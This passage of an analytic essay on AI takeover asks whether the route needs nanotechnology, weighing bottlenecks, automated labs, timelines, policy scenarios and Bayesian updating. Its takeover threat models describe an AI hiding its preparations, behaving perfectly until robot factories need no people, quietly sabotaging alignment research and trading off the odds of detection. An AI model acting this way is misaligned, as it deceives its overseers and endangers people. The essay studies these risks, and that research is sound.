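Slow experiments would hinder nanotechnology more than any other route. One commenter on LessWrong accepted that a sequence of steps from proteins to diamondoid machines may exist, but said the data people have collected may not contain enough information to work it out. The AI would then have to secure many microscopes and vacuum chambers, test how tiny parts bond, use the results to improve its simulations, and move on to larger parts. Another commenter argued that if nobody has the data to tell which of two common painkillers works better, a superintelligence can't tell either, though it might find out quickly if it could measure activity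 in patients' brains.

Engineered organisms face much the same problem, although the AI could start from cells that already work. A new pathogen would need less invention than a new kind of factory, but a commenter thought it came close to assuming magic to expect an AI to design, without testing, one that spreads everywhere unnoticed and then kills. Robots rely on familiar engineering, and companies are already paying for the trials. Persuasion is the easiest to practise, because an AI that talks to millions of people gets results within minutes.

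Manufacturing and transport limit robots in particular. One commenter calculated that a takeover that starts small and finishes in ninety days requires industry to double about once a week. Moving parts between factories takes days, and shipping them from East Asia to Europe takes about a month, so an industry growing that fast would have to make nearly everything close to where it was used. Replicators that live on air and sunlight would do this automatically, as would algae.

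Energy is the weakest of the six bottlenecks. Sunlight could support diamondoid machines that double every day, and on Binder's estimates a solar power supply could double faster than the robots and chips that use it. An AI that had just killed everyone would be short of power for a while, because the grid would soon fail, but it could prepare solar panels and batteries beforehand. Chips are a much more serious limit for any route that relies on ordinary computers, because chips wear out and their supply chain is hard to copy.

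All five routes begin with human helpers, from the stranger with the beaker to the builders of the first robot factories, so they share a potential bottleneck. RAND's researchers likewise found the same four requirements in all three of their extinction scenarios. But a shared requirement has little effect if it is easy to meet. Finding a few people who will do odd jobs for money isn't difficult, so $s$ is close to one for a plan that needs only that. Finding thousands who will keep a secret for years is much harder.

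Detection links the routes in a different way, because people who discovered one plan might shut down the AI and end all the others. MIRI's point that a superintelligence could prepare many approaches at once leaves out this cost. Suppose that each route has an independent 20% chance of working, and that preparing each one carries a separate 20% chance of exposing the AI. If any exposure is fatal to it, an AI that prepares $n$ routes succeeds with probability

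$$0.8^n(1 - 0.8^n)$$

The AI's chance of success is 16% with one route, 25% with three and 22% with five, so each route added after the third lowers it.

The usefulness of an imperfect safeguard also depends on what happens when an attacker is caught. A participant in another LessWrong discussion gave the example of defences that worked 93% of the time in an experiment. An attacker who can try ten times without consequences has about a 52% chance of getting past them, compared with 7% if the first failure ends the attack for good. People don't always react that firmly, though. For example, OpenAI paused only briefly after the Hugging Face attack.

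The entries suggest that the five routes fall into two groups. Nanotechnology and engineered organisms need fast experiments, but then avoid most of the problems of industry. The other three need people to cooperate for years, by building robots or obeying orders. If each group's condition has a 25% chance of holding, independently of the other, and each route works 80% of the time when its condition holds, the chance that at least one route works is about 43%. Removing nanotechnology lowers it only to 40%, because engineered organisms can take its place. Removing both lowers it to 25%. A critic who wants to rule out a fast takeover that needs little human help must therefore also find a flaw in the biological route.

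### Does superintelligence make logistics trivial?

One commenter on LessWrong thinks that assumptions about supply lines explain much of the disagreement between people who expect doom and people who are less worried. The commenter thinks a significant part of the estimated probability of doom depends on assuming that a superintelligence could make logistics trivial. War and industry normally need long supply lines, but Drexler's nanomachines would let an AI's forces make what they needed wherever they were.

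Without such machines, the AI would have to do a lot of physical work to get chips and robots before it could fight. Copies that escaped from a company's data centre would have few suitable computers to run on. The AI's best chance would then be to stay inside the company and subvert it from there, where its developers could watch it, test it and perhaps even make a deal with it. The commenter expected a technology that eliminates supply lines to take at least a year of real-world experiments, but didn't claim it was impossible.

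One critic replied that an AI wouldn't need nanotechnology to move quickly. Within days or weeks, it could earn or steal a lot of money, break into most of the world's computers, and hire, bribe, threaten or trick people into helping it. The critic noted that Stalin took control of Russia with ordinary human intelligence, and asked why an AI couldn't do something similar.

The commenter replied that Stalin took a long time to gain power, already held a powerful post and took over a country that already had industry, so he didn't have to build a civilisation from almost nothing. That's a good reply to the claim about days or weeks, but it also shows how an AI could avoid the logistics problem altogether. An AI that takes over a working state gets its railways, power stations and chip suppliers. The commenter expected a successful AI takeover to look much more like Stalin's than like a sudden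 strike.

The argument is stronger against an AI that kills people first. The commenter initially guessed that if the economy wasn't already automated, such an AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild, because it would have little computing power and the most accessible natural resources would be gone. This estimate seems too long, since the AI would inherit cities full of refined metal and many machines. But most of its original chips would fail within even a tenth of that time, so it would have to restart chip production long before it had rebuilt everything else.

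Another participant thought that the lack of "near-magical" nanotechnology probably ruled out the fastest takeovers but made little difference in the long run. They argued that powerful people want more power and companies want better quarterly results, so an AI that offered both would get permission to build robot mines and factories. They suspected this would be easier and quicker than inventing a compact machine that copies itself from raw materials.

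Nobody has measured how many people's estimates depend on logistics being trivial. The criticism that takeover arguments assume easy logistics fits the sudden strike in *AGI Ruin* well, but not Christiano's scenarios, in which people keep the supply chains running while they lose control of what they are for. A commenter on bhauth's post called the claim that an AI could use nanotechnology or biotechnology to make computers without giant supply chains or slow experiments "exactly the assertion people are asking for evidence of". Defenders of a fast takeover have offered little evidence for it beyond Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that testing would be quick.

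### Are people already removing the limits?

Even if all of these limits hold today, they may not hold for long, because companies and governments have their own reasons to remove several of them, most clearly the slowness of experiments.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by researchers at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes an effort to make proteins more cheaply using the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5, a language model, designed a batch of experiments, robots mixed the ingredients and measured the results, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months with little human intervention. According to the abstract, the cost per gram of protein fell to 40% below the best previous result, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

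The project improved a known recipe, which is a long way from inventing a self-copying machine. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes its limitations as significant. The project also replaced one bottleneck with another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* explains that automated laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens, so the price of the ingredients becomes the limiting factor.

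Other laboratories are moving in the same direction:

- A system called PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, one every six minutes, to make a lead-free nanomaterial shine more brightly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية* (2026).
- A laboratory in Shanghai can do research without human operators, as Lin (2026), in *China opens first unmanned AI-driven laboratory in Shanghai*, reports. Qazinform's *Shanghai opens China’s first fully unmanned AI research laboratory* (2026) adds that its early trials included formulas for cosmetics and detergents.
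- AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinates more than twenty kinds of instrument, but Playtech's *Inteligența artificială conduce singură un laborator din China* notes that people still have to load the chemicals, maintain the equipment and supervise the site.
- Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, has software that turns a scientist's request into instructions for a robot, a job that can otherwise take weeks. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* says that automating the work lets researchers do five to ten times more experiments than they could by hand.

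The director of PNNL's robotics centre expects autonomy to "touch every experiment in five years" there. PNNL wants the pace of discovery to depend only on how fast the physical or biological process runs. That would still leave a limit, because cells take time to grow and materials take time to age, whoever is watching them. Suppose that human delays make up 80% of a research programme and automation makes that part ten times faster. The programme then takes

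$$0.2 + \frac{0.8}{10} = 0.28$$

of its original time. Sixty years would become about seventeen. Eliminating the human delays completely would still leave twelve.

Automation also helps some routes sooner than others. Most of these systems mix liquids and measure the results, which suits work on proteins and cells. None of them repairs a microscope tip or places carbon atoms on diamond. So if automated laboratories open up a new route to takeover in the next few years, it will probably be a biological one. An AI using someone else's automated laboratory would need fewer human helpers, but the owners could record every experiment it ordered, so it might be easier to catch than an AI with a well-paid accomplice.

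Industry is also making more robots. Qazinform mentions a report that China is projected to produce 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026, about seven times as many as it shipped in 2025. If those robots become useful, people will have eased another bottleneck that the routes share, without an AI having to plan it.

As people remove the limits on the other routes, the total danger grows but nanotechnology contributes less to it. In the earlier example, where every route except nanotechnology depended on the shared condition, nanotechnology added 15 points when that condition had a 25% chance of holding. If automation raises that chance to 60%, the total chance of takeover rises from 40% to 68%, but nanotechnology adds only 8 points. At 90%, the total is 92% and nanotechnology adds only 2. Better laboratories might also make nanotechnology more likely to work, but its chance of working would have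 to rise from 20% to nearly 40% for it to add 15 points again at the 60% level.

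## Would takeover come later, or be less likely, without nanotechnology?

If molecular nanotechnology were impossible to build, an AI that could plan a takeover would still arrive at about the same time, because AI companies train their systems with chips, data and electricity. But the lack of nanotechnology might add years to the takeover lag, which is the time between that AI's arrival and the day it could physically complete its plan.

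### The arrival date and the lag

Forecasters who estimate $A$ usually look at how much computing power companies use for training, how quickly algorithms improve, how long the tasks that AI systems can finish are, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues based the dates in *AI 2027* on trends like these. Nanotechnology isn't one of the inputs. Cotra's 2026 forecast of self-sufficient AI is a partial exception because it covers the lag as well as the arrival, and she counts small, partly biological replicators as one way AI could become self-sufficient. But she and Lee disagreed mostly about robots, chips and unwritten knowledge.

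Nanotechnology could still affect when the most powerful AIs arrive. One commenter suggested that the first superintelligence, running on the chips available at the time, might not be clever enough to design nanotechnology and would have to build much more hardware first, which could take many years. A commenter on titotal's post called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the AI would need far more computing power to invent nanotechnology and might need nanotechnology to get that computing power. The delay matters less if a weaker AI could take over without nanotechnology.

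A longer lag lowers the chance of a takeover by any given date, even if it makes no difference in the end. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI able to plan a takeover has a 5% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 on, and that it always succeeds eventually. With no lag, the chance of a takeover by the end of 2050 is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\%$$

With a ten-year lag, the AI has to arrive by the end of 2040, and the chance falls to

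$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$$

By the end of 2100 the two figures are 98% and 96%, so a ten-year lag barely changes the odds for the whole century. The lag does matter to somebody making plans for the 2040s.

The lag with nanotechnology may not be short either. One commenter on LessWrong split Yudkowsky's view into two claims. The first, from Drexler, is that human scientists could develop nanotechnology within a lifetime with great effort. The second is that a superintelligence could do research thousands of times faster, cutting thirty years to a few days. But faster thinking wouldn't shorten the waits for reactions and equipment, so the research could still take years.

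A commenter on titotal's post who runs a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology also expected the work to take years. The founder said that simulations practical to run leave out forces that matter at that scale, and that precise predictions about diamondoid reactions had failed in the laboratory. Another commenter suggested that a superintelligence could email a laboratory to ask for the most useful measurements. The founder answered that no laboratory was doing the relevant research or could easily start without years of preparation, and that an AI couldn't plausibly do it in secret. This is one person's opinion, but the founder has a stake in the technology being possible.

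If the nanotechnology and robot routes would both take years, nanotechnology saves less time than its short doubling time suggests. For example, an AI might wait six years for its first replicator and then need only days more, while an AI using robots might need ten years in total.

### Would weaker AIs act first?

Christiano (2022) doubts that nanotechnology would determine when a takeover happens. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he argues that by the time an AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will already exist that either kill people "in more boring ways" or have transformed human research. The commenter who imagined ten thousand immortal scientists held a similar view.

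Christiano's main reason is that companies constantly train their systems to do impressive things. This training would weed out the kind of AI Yudkowsky often imagines, which hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to strike. Christiano therefore expects an AI that could develop nanotechnology to come after others that had done something slightly less impressive. He also expects AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, which would involve many people at first.

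If each route $i$ has its own arrival date and lag, the takeover comes at

$$D = \min_i (A_i + L_i)$$

Suppose AIs that could take control through people arrive in 2032 and need six years to do it, finishing in 2038. Suppose also that AIs that could build nanotechnology arrive in 2035 and need two years to take control with it, finishing in 2037. Without nanotechnology, takeover would then come one year later. If the nanotechnology route took four years instead of two, it would finish in 2039, so removing it would not delay takeover.

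If Yudkowsky is right that AI capability will jump sharply, AIs capable of each route to takeover would arrive at almost the same time, and the date of takeover would depend on which route is quickest to carry out. That favours nanotechnology if testing is quick. If Christiano is right that progress will be gradual, AIs would start on the slower routes earlier. The importance of nanotechnology therefore depends partly on how AI develops.

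Christiano argues that training rewards an AI for showing what it can do, but he also agrees that AIs with a very wide range of motives would perform well, because performing well helps an AI keep its influence. So people might watch AI systems do more impressive work every year and still not know what those systems would do with real power.

In the thread under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one participant pointed out that nanotechnology could also come after a takeover. Another replied that if an AI can invent it only after defeating humanity, it doesn't affect whether the AI can defeat humanity. That seems right, though nanotechnology could still affect how long any survivors lasted.

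### Dying without warning

A different commenter on titotal's post thought one story depended on nanotechnology: the one in which AI kills everyone with no warning and no signs of preparation. In that story, a superintelligence quickly builds itself more computing hardware without maintaining a worldwide supply chain. The commenter thought this was probably the AI's best plan if it could get its first nanofactory working without a long series of slow, expensive experiments. If it couldn't, the commenter considered the story unlikely, but didn't think this made civilisation invulnerable.

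The argument is good, but a long lag doesn't guarantee a long warning, because people get a warning only from the preparation they can see and understand.

An AI could do some of the preparation without being noticed. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that factories able to copy themselves would be nearly as dangerous as nanobots, though the post's author suspects that Drexler is right. It relies on an estimate that the factories could double in number every five weeks, which would make them very dangerous within a few years. The AI might build the first ones in secret, or have an ordinary factory make them. Growing from one factory to a million takes twenty doublings, or about two years. If nobody worried until there were a thousand, people would have less than a year before there were a million. A commenter on the post expected much slower copying, and guessed that a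 machine shop would need around five years just to copy the parts of itself that it could make.

The AI could also prepare in full view. Another commenter on the post said that robot security guards would remind almost everyone of *The Terminator*, so an AI that needed robot factories would behave perfectly until the factories could run without people. The commenter expected it to befriend everyone and tell investors and governments about the amazing possibilities.

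Christiano thinks takeover could be abrupt even without nanotechnology. He sees a good chance that a catastrophe would look like a "coup", in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. He thinks giving AI control of killer robots might bring this forward, but by less than a year compared with a world where AI only does research. He also expects the world to go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, or possibly months. On his view, the delay without nanotechnology could be fairly short, and people could see robots everywhere and still be surprised when takeover happened.

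### When would a longer lag lower the odds?

People might discover an AI's secret plan. If the risk of discovery is 10% a year, the plan stays hidden for $t$ years with probability $0.9^t$, which is 90% for one year and about 35% for ten. At that rate, taking a ten-year route instead of a one-year route cuts the AI's chance of keeping its plan secret by more than half.

Discovery hurts the AI only if people act on it, and in *AI 2027* the committee had the evidence but voted to carry on. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year and people stop the AI in three cases out of ten, the yearly risk to the plan is 3%, and the AI has a 74% chance of getting through ten years.

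A patient AI could also do honest work for most of the lag. If it takes suspicious steps only in the last two of ten years, it has an 81% chance of staying hidden. Meanwhile, people might give it the factories, money and authority that it would otherwise have to steal. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that this is the most plausible story. In his version, the AIs may quietly sabotage research on their own alignment, but otherwise they do "lots of good stuff", such as curing diseases, and people conclude that everything has gone well.

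Waiting is risky for the AI, since its developer might retrain it or a rival might overtake it. But an AI that people trust can safely wait much longer than one that is hiding from them, and the yearly risk of exposure is a poor guide to how long a trusted AI can wait.

People would benefit most from a longer lag if it let them recover from mistakes. The commenter who pictured the AI as everybody's best friend thought that an AI only slightly better than humans, with nothing more powerful than robot factories, might leave people "two or three shots at alignment". Suppose each attempt to build an aligned AI has an independent 40% chance of success. With one attempt, people succeed 40% of the time. With three, they succeed

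$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$$

of the time, provided that they notice every failure before it kills them. If they notice only half of the failures in time, the figure drops to about 56%. The commenter warned that using these chances would take a lot of coordination, which would be hard with the AI already "whispering in the ears of leaders".

They could also use the time for research. Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's point that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures before then. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he expects it to greatly speed up alignment research too. Aligned AIs could also use up the easy opportunities, or "free energy", that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. Ten years would allow more progress on all of this than one year would. But Christiano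 also says that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they don't have to use the time well.

More time can also make things worse, because more companies would become able to build a dangerous AI. Another commenter on the Drexler post suggested that AIs only modestly smarter than people might see a superintelligence as a threat to themselves and, once they had enough influence, insist on slowing down until somebody understood alignment. That would lengthen the lag, but by then people would already depend on the judgement of AIs powerful enough to insist on a slowdown.

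A longer lag therefore makes takeover less likely if the AI has to do things that people can detect and would respond to. It makes little difference if the AI's preparations are things people would want it to do anyway.

### Foom, Thump and Whimper

Commenters on bhauth's reply to Yudkowsky discussed what these differences would mean for policy. One divided takeovers into three kinds, Foom, Thump and Whimper, and another listed a different response to each.

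| Scenario | What happens | Does it need nanotechnology? | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foom | An AI becomes far smarter than people very fast and soon needs no human industry | It needs nanotechnology or another very fast replicator | Pause AI development before it can start |
| Thump | An AI improves fairly fast and gains partial independence, perhaps by helping a country that nobody can conquer | No | Fund a large government effort to build AI that people can control, and keep up in the arms race |
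| Whimper | AI slowly makes people irrelevant until they can no longer turn it all off | No | Give people trustworthy AI assistants, and perhaps brain implants, so that nobody can trick them out of power |

The commenter who named the three kinds thought Thump was the most likely. It would involve a standoff like the Cold War, with people and a rogue AI on one side and people and controlled AIs on the other. The commenter wanted countries to agree now to ally against any nation provably working with a rogue AI. Someone else added "splat", in which a coalition of people and AI wrongly believes it can't lose a war, and the fighting destroys supply chains too complicated to rebuild. This would be a takeover only if an AI survived to take control.

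Without nanotechnology, Foom becomes much less likely, though engineered organisms might still make it possible. Thump and Whimper remain possible. Partial regulation could also achieve more, as a calculation by the commenter who listed the policies helps show. Suppose ten equal groups of countries could build dangerous AI and nine of them restrict it. The tenth has a tenth of the total resources, so its AI needs $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, extra doublings to reach the same size. If industry doubles every week, as the commenter thought a ninety-day takeover would require, the restrictions delay this by a little over three weeks. If it doubles every 1.2 years, as Binder estimates for today's methods, the delay is about four years, which gives the other nine time to respond.

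Slower scenarios would also let governments see what was happening and change the rules as they went. Preventing Foom would require strict laws against something that has never happened and sounds like science fiction, and governments find such laws hard to pass. Other commenters pointed out that a slower pace wouldn't guarantee an effective response, because a superhumanly persuasive AI could talk governments out of acting, or someone could use AI to make biological weapons that threw them into chaos.

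One commenter thought that the measures that would help against Foom were almost entirely different from those that would help against Whimper. They suggested taking easy precautions against both, but checking that a threat was realistic before making large sacrifices to prevent it. The measures probably overlap more than that. A limit on the capability of AI systems would work against all three kinds of takeover, and tests of whether an AI could run a power grid or a chip plant by itself would be useful against both Thump and Whimper. But some measures conflict. Someone worried about Foom would want every country to stop, while someone worried about Thump might want their own country to hurry.

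### How much do physical obstacles change forecasters' odds?

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that examined why informed people disagree so much about the danger from AI. The project followed up a larger 2022 tournament and brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters with opposing views in April and May 2023. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other.

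Over a longer period, the two groups were much closer. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the sceptics' long-term concern one of the most thought-provoking conclusions of this work. The two pairs of figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes outcomes much milder than an existential catastrophe. Still, they suggest that some of the disagreement is about speed. A sceptic could believe that physical obstacles will hold AI back for centuries, but not necessarily for ever.

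Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change people's minds. One was whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. That question is mainly about the arrival of dangerous AI, and we would learn little from the answer about what such an AI could build. On average, the answer to even one of the best questions they found would close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

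None of these figures isolates nanotechnology, and nobody seems to have published a survey that asks forecasters for the odds of takeover with and without it. Such a survey would need to ask about at least two dates. Forecasters who think nanotechnology would only make takeover faster would give lower odds without it for 2050 but nearly the same odds for 2100, while those who think the extra years would let people prevent takeover would give lower odds without it for both dates.

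## Should the failure of a leading example lower confidence in the conclusion?

If titotal and bhauth are right and nobody will ever build diamondoid bacteria, a believer in AI takeover could drop the example and keep the conclusion, as Yudkowsky has partly done. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, readers argued about whether people who lose their favourite example should also become less confident in the conclusion it illustrated.

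### The ship and the saboteur

One commenter wrote that an AI wouldn't need diamondoid technology, because highly engineered bacteria could do the job. Another objected to this change of example with an analogy. Alice keeps telling people that a ship will sink because its boilers are going to explode. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice then says the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but the commenter thought her listeners should trust her forecast somewhat less, particularly if she had founded a group that talks about why the ship will sink.

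One reply compared a hostile superintelligence to a saboteur on a ship, and the diamondoid bacteria to an exploding boiler. The theory had always been sabotage, and the boiler was one possible answer when people kept asking how anybody could sabotage a ship. It was never the reason for expecting the ship to sink. A counter-reply said that this changes little. If Alice predicts that a lone saboteur will sink the ship, and always says "by exploding the boiler" when asked how, then learning that he can't explode the boiler is some evidence that he is less dangerous.

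In a longer version, the saboteur is MacGyver, the television hero who improvises his way out of trouble with whatever is lying around. Alice writes a 43-point list, the same length as *AGI Ruin*, and offers the boiler plan in point 2 as her lower bound. Bob's long answer ends cautiously, much as titotal's post does. He thinks a saboteur would make an explosion more likely but would still have to get past the other guard, and he admits he is guessing about MacGyver. After reading Bob, the commenter who told this version would think the boilers a little less likely to explode, but wouldn't "measurably" change their estimate of how likely the ship was to sink.

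The commenter who told the original ship story asked whether that meant no change or only a small one. If Alice's side offered ten ways for MacGyver to sink the ship, chosen because they were the clearest, and all ten failed, it would be strange not to become less worried at all. If ten failures should lower our confidence, presumably one should lower it by a smaller amount. The commenter also imagined a world in which Alice's side had never given any examples and had only praised MacGyver's skill at improvising. Most people would find the danger less believable in that world, and each failed example brings us closer to it.

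Somebody else thought chess was a better comparison. In their example, a person predicts that MacGyver would win from a given position with a specific ten-move sequence, tries to demonstrate this, and loses. Should that change anyone's mind about MacGyver?

If an amateur fails to show how a known grandmaster would win a position, that should hardly lower our confidence that the grandmaster would win. But we know that grandmasters beat amateurs because they have played a great many games, and no superintelligence has ever played against humanity. And even a grandmaster can't win some positions, such as one where he has only a king left. If we don't know whether MacGyver's position is winnable, the failed demonstration is weak evidence that it isn't, as well as evidence of the demonstrator's limits.

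The MacGyver commenter then explained that they meant "measurably" literally. An estimate of 56.4% before Bob's answer would still be 56.4% afterwards, because nobody can measure a change of less than about 0.1 percentage points in a belief like this. The commenter asked the other side how large a change they meant by "somewhat".

### Working it out with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule answers that question once we supply some starting figures. It tells us how far a piece of evidence should move a probability.

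Imagine 100 equally likely worlds. In 80 of them, an AI has at least one sufficient route, meaning a way to take over that would work. In the other 20 it has none, so the leading example must fail there. Suppose the example also fails in half of the 80 worlds that have a route, where the AI would have to use a different one. The example then fails in 60 worlds, 40 of which still contain a route. Learning that it fails should therefore lower our confidence that a route exists from 80% to 40 out of 60, or 67%.

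If the example fails in 90% of the 80 worlds that have a route, it fails in 72 of them, and it also fails in the 20 worlds that have none. Confidence that there is a route then drops only from 80% to 72 out of 92, or 78%.

Write $R$ for "some sufficient route exists" and $F$ for "the example fails". The general formula is

$$P(R \mid F) = \frac{P(R)\,P(F \mid R)}{P(R)\,P(F \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(F \mid \text{not } R)}$$

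Here $P(F \mid \text{not } R)$ is 1, so with a starting figure of 80%, the updated figure depends only on $P(F \mid R)$, the chance that the example fails even though some route exists.

| Chance that the example fails even if a route exists | Chance we gave the example of working beforehand | Confidence that a route exists, after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
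| 90% | 8% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 79.8% |

The commenter with the ship was therefore right that confidence should fall. It stays the same only if we were already certain that the example wouldn't work. In the second row, success would have raised our confidence from 80% to 100%. Before we know the result, our confidence has to equal the average of what we would believe after a success and after a failure, weighted by their probabilities, which is $0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 67\% = 80\%$. So anyone who would have become more confident if the Nottingham team had placed its carbon atoms must become somewhat less confident because it didn't.

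But the MacGyver commenter could also be right that the change is too small to notice. For a definite failure to lower 56.4% by less than 0.1 points, the commenter must have given the boiler plan less than about a 0.25% chance of working beforehand. If Bob only halved its chances, the limit is about 0.5%. That position is consistent, but it's odd to hold it while calling the plan a lower bound. If Alice tells people that the boilers alone would be enough to sink the ship, she can't say, once they turn out to be sound, that she never expected much from them.

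Small reductions in confidence also add up. Suppose we are 80% confident that a route to takeover exists, and that if one does, each of ten examples has an independent 10% chance of working. The first failure lowers our confidence by less than two points. All ten would fail about 35% of the time even if a route exists, so ten failures lower our confidence to 58%.

These figures assume the failure is certain, but titotal didn't claim to have proved that. Someone who gave the diamondoid bacteria a 40% chance of working before reading the chemistry, and 10% after, should end up about 70% confident in the conclusion instead of 67%.

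### Which figure is right?

The choice between 67% and 78% depends partly on how Yudkowsky picked the example. The failure of a plan drawn at random from a hundred decent ones would tell us little about the rest, but if he picked it as the strongest, the others are presumably weaker and its failure counts for more. He has described his choice both ways. In his 2006 draft he said it was just a scenario he happened to think of, but in *AGI Ruin* he said he used it because people had analysed the physics in detail. The later reason, if taken seriously, favours a figure closer to 67%.

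Repeated use of an example also matters, because someone who defends a conclusion for more than fifteen years has plenty of time to find a better one. If they keep using the same example, better ones may be scarce. But they may have kept it only because they were used to it or because their readers already knew it.

How many examples survive and when they were proposed probably matter most. Alice mentioned the sandbar only after Bob had dealt with the boilers, so it looks as if she would have found a reason for the ship to sink whatever he said. Yudkowsky is in a better position because he mentioned other routes in 2006 and 2022, well before titotal's post, though in too little detail for critics to test them properly.

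The engineered bacteria discussed in the thread were a similarly uncertain example. One commenter agreed that they would be easier to make than diamondoid machines but wasn't sure they could go unnoticed or strike at a reliable time. Another pointed to the Great Oxidation Event, more than two billion years ago, when microbes released oxygen into the air that was probably poisonous to much of the life around them. It's a good example of microbes changing a whole planet, but the change took many millions of years.

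The figure also depends on which conclusion we are testing. Several published scenarios reach eventual AI control without any microscopic machines, so the failure of diamondoid bacteria should lower confidence in that conclusion by a few points at most. Far fewer examples support the claim that everyone will die without warning. Someone who believed it because of the diamondoid bacteria might reasonably end up below 67%. So might anyone who thinks that whatever stopped the bacteria, such as the need for slow experiments, would also stop most of the alternatives.

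### The conclusion, the lower bound and the person

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so we can't tell from a failed prediction alone which of them to give up. If the diamondoid bacteria can't work, we might become less sure that AI could take over, that anybody has found a lower bound on its abilities, or that Yudkowsky is a good judge of such things, though the failure doesn't count equally against all three.

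The failure of a leading example does the most damage to the lower bound, since a plan that doesn't work sets no useful minimum. During the quarrel over static cling, Yudkowsky still argued that molecular systems far stronger than living things are possible, and that this sets a lower bound on how an uncaring AI could kill people. By then he had moved from diamond to a wider class of materials, which is harder to refute. But Drexler's detailed calculations were about particular stiff machines and don't automatically apply to the wider class.

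One reader had always taken "diamondoid bacteria" as shorthand for any organism that combines the abilities of evolution and engineering, such as a cell that uses materials only factories can produce today. On that reading, ten months of poor results from microscope experiments in Nottingham hardly affect the example. But the claim that people have already analysed the example in detail is weaker, because nobody has done that for such a broad category.

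Another commenter drew a similar distinction, arguing that Drexler chose diamond in *Nanosystems* as a hard test case, not as something a nanofactory would have to be able to make. The commenter therefore thought the failure to build with diamond was little evidence about whether nanofactories are possible in principle, and better evidence of how badly Drexler had underestimated the practical obstacles.

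Yudkowsky's record raises the same issue. In 1999 he noted that Drexler's ballpark date for molecular nanotechnology, as of 1995, had been 2015. He suspected that things had sped up since then, and guessed "no later than 2010". Both dates have passed, and researchers are still nowhere near a nanofactory.

Scott Alexander argues in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality* that showing a movement's founder was fallible doesn't refute the movement. Isaac Newton thought the dimensions of Solomon's Temple held the key to the universe, which is a poor argument against gravity. That's right, but anyone can check Newton's theory of gravity by watching the planets. A forecast about machines that don't exist is much harder to check, so readers who don't know the chemistry have to rely more on the forecaster's judgement.

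The 1999 guess, which was much too short, was about how long it would take to get from theory to a working machine. The dispute over diamondoid bacteria is mostly about the same question, except that a superintelligence would do the work instead of people. So the old mistake is a reason to be wary of his 2008 guess that an AI might need only a week, and of his and Soares's more recent guess that testing wouldn't take very long. It has much less bearing on whether an AI's goals would conflict with ours.

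One wrong forecast that somebody made at about twenty doesn't establish a track record. A fair tally would also include his successes, such as correctly expecting that AI would become good at predicting how proteins fold. The nanotechnology company founder who commented on titotal's post called the forecaster's predictions about AI danger consistently and wildly wrong. The founder's main evidence was that human-level AI hadn't immediately turned into superintelligence, but that assumes we have had human-level AI since 2017, which most people would dispute.

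### Vivid stories and missing ones

Readers may also have believed the diamondoid story too readily. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. In 1982 they had asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. A second group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

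"An AI emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, a stranger mixes the proteins in a beaker, and the machines kill everybody" can't be more likely than "an AI kills everybody". The detailed version may still feel more likely, because each step helps readers picture the next. Yudkowsky knows this, and he described the experiment with the forecasters in another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A reader who was confident because the story was vivid should become less confident, perhaps by a lot, even if the chemistry works.

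Detail can also be good evidence. If someone claims that a locked room has another way out, a floor plan with a hatch marked on it should persuade us more than a confident tone, though the plan helps only if the hatch exists.

Conversely, people underestimate possibilities that nobody has described to them. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. Those who saw the full diagram put about 8% under "all other problems". Another group's diagram left out three of the causes, including starter and ignition faults. That group should have put about 47% under "all other problems", since the missing causes now belonged there, but they put only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

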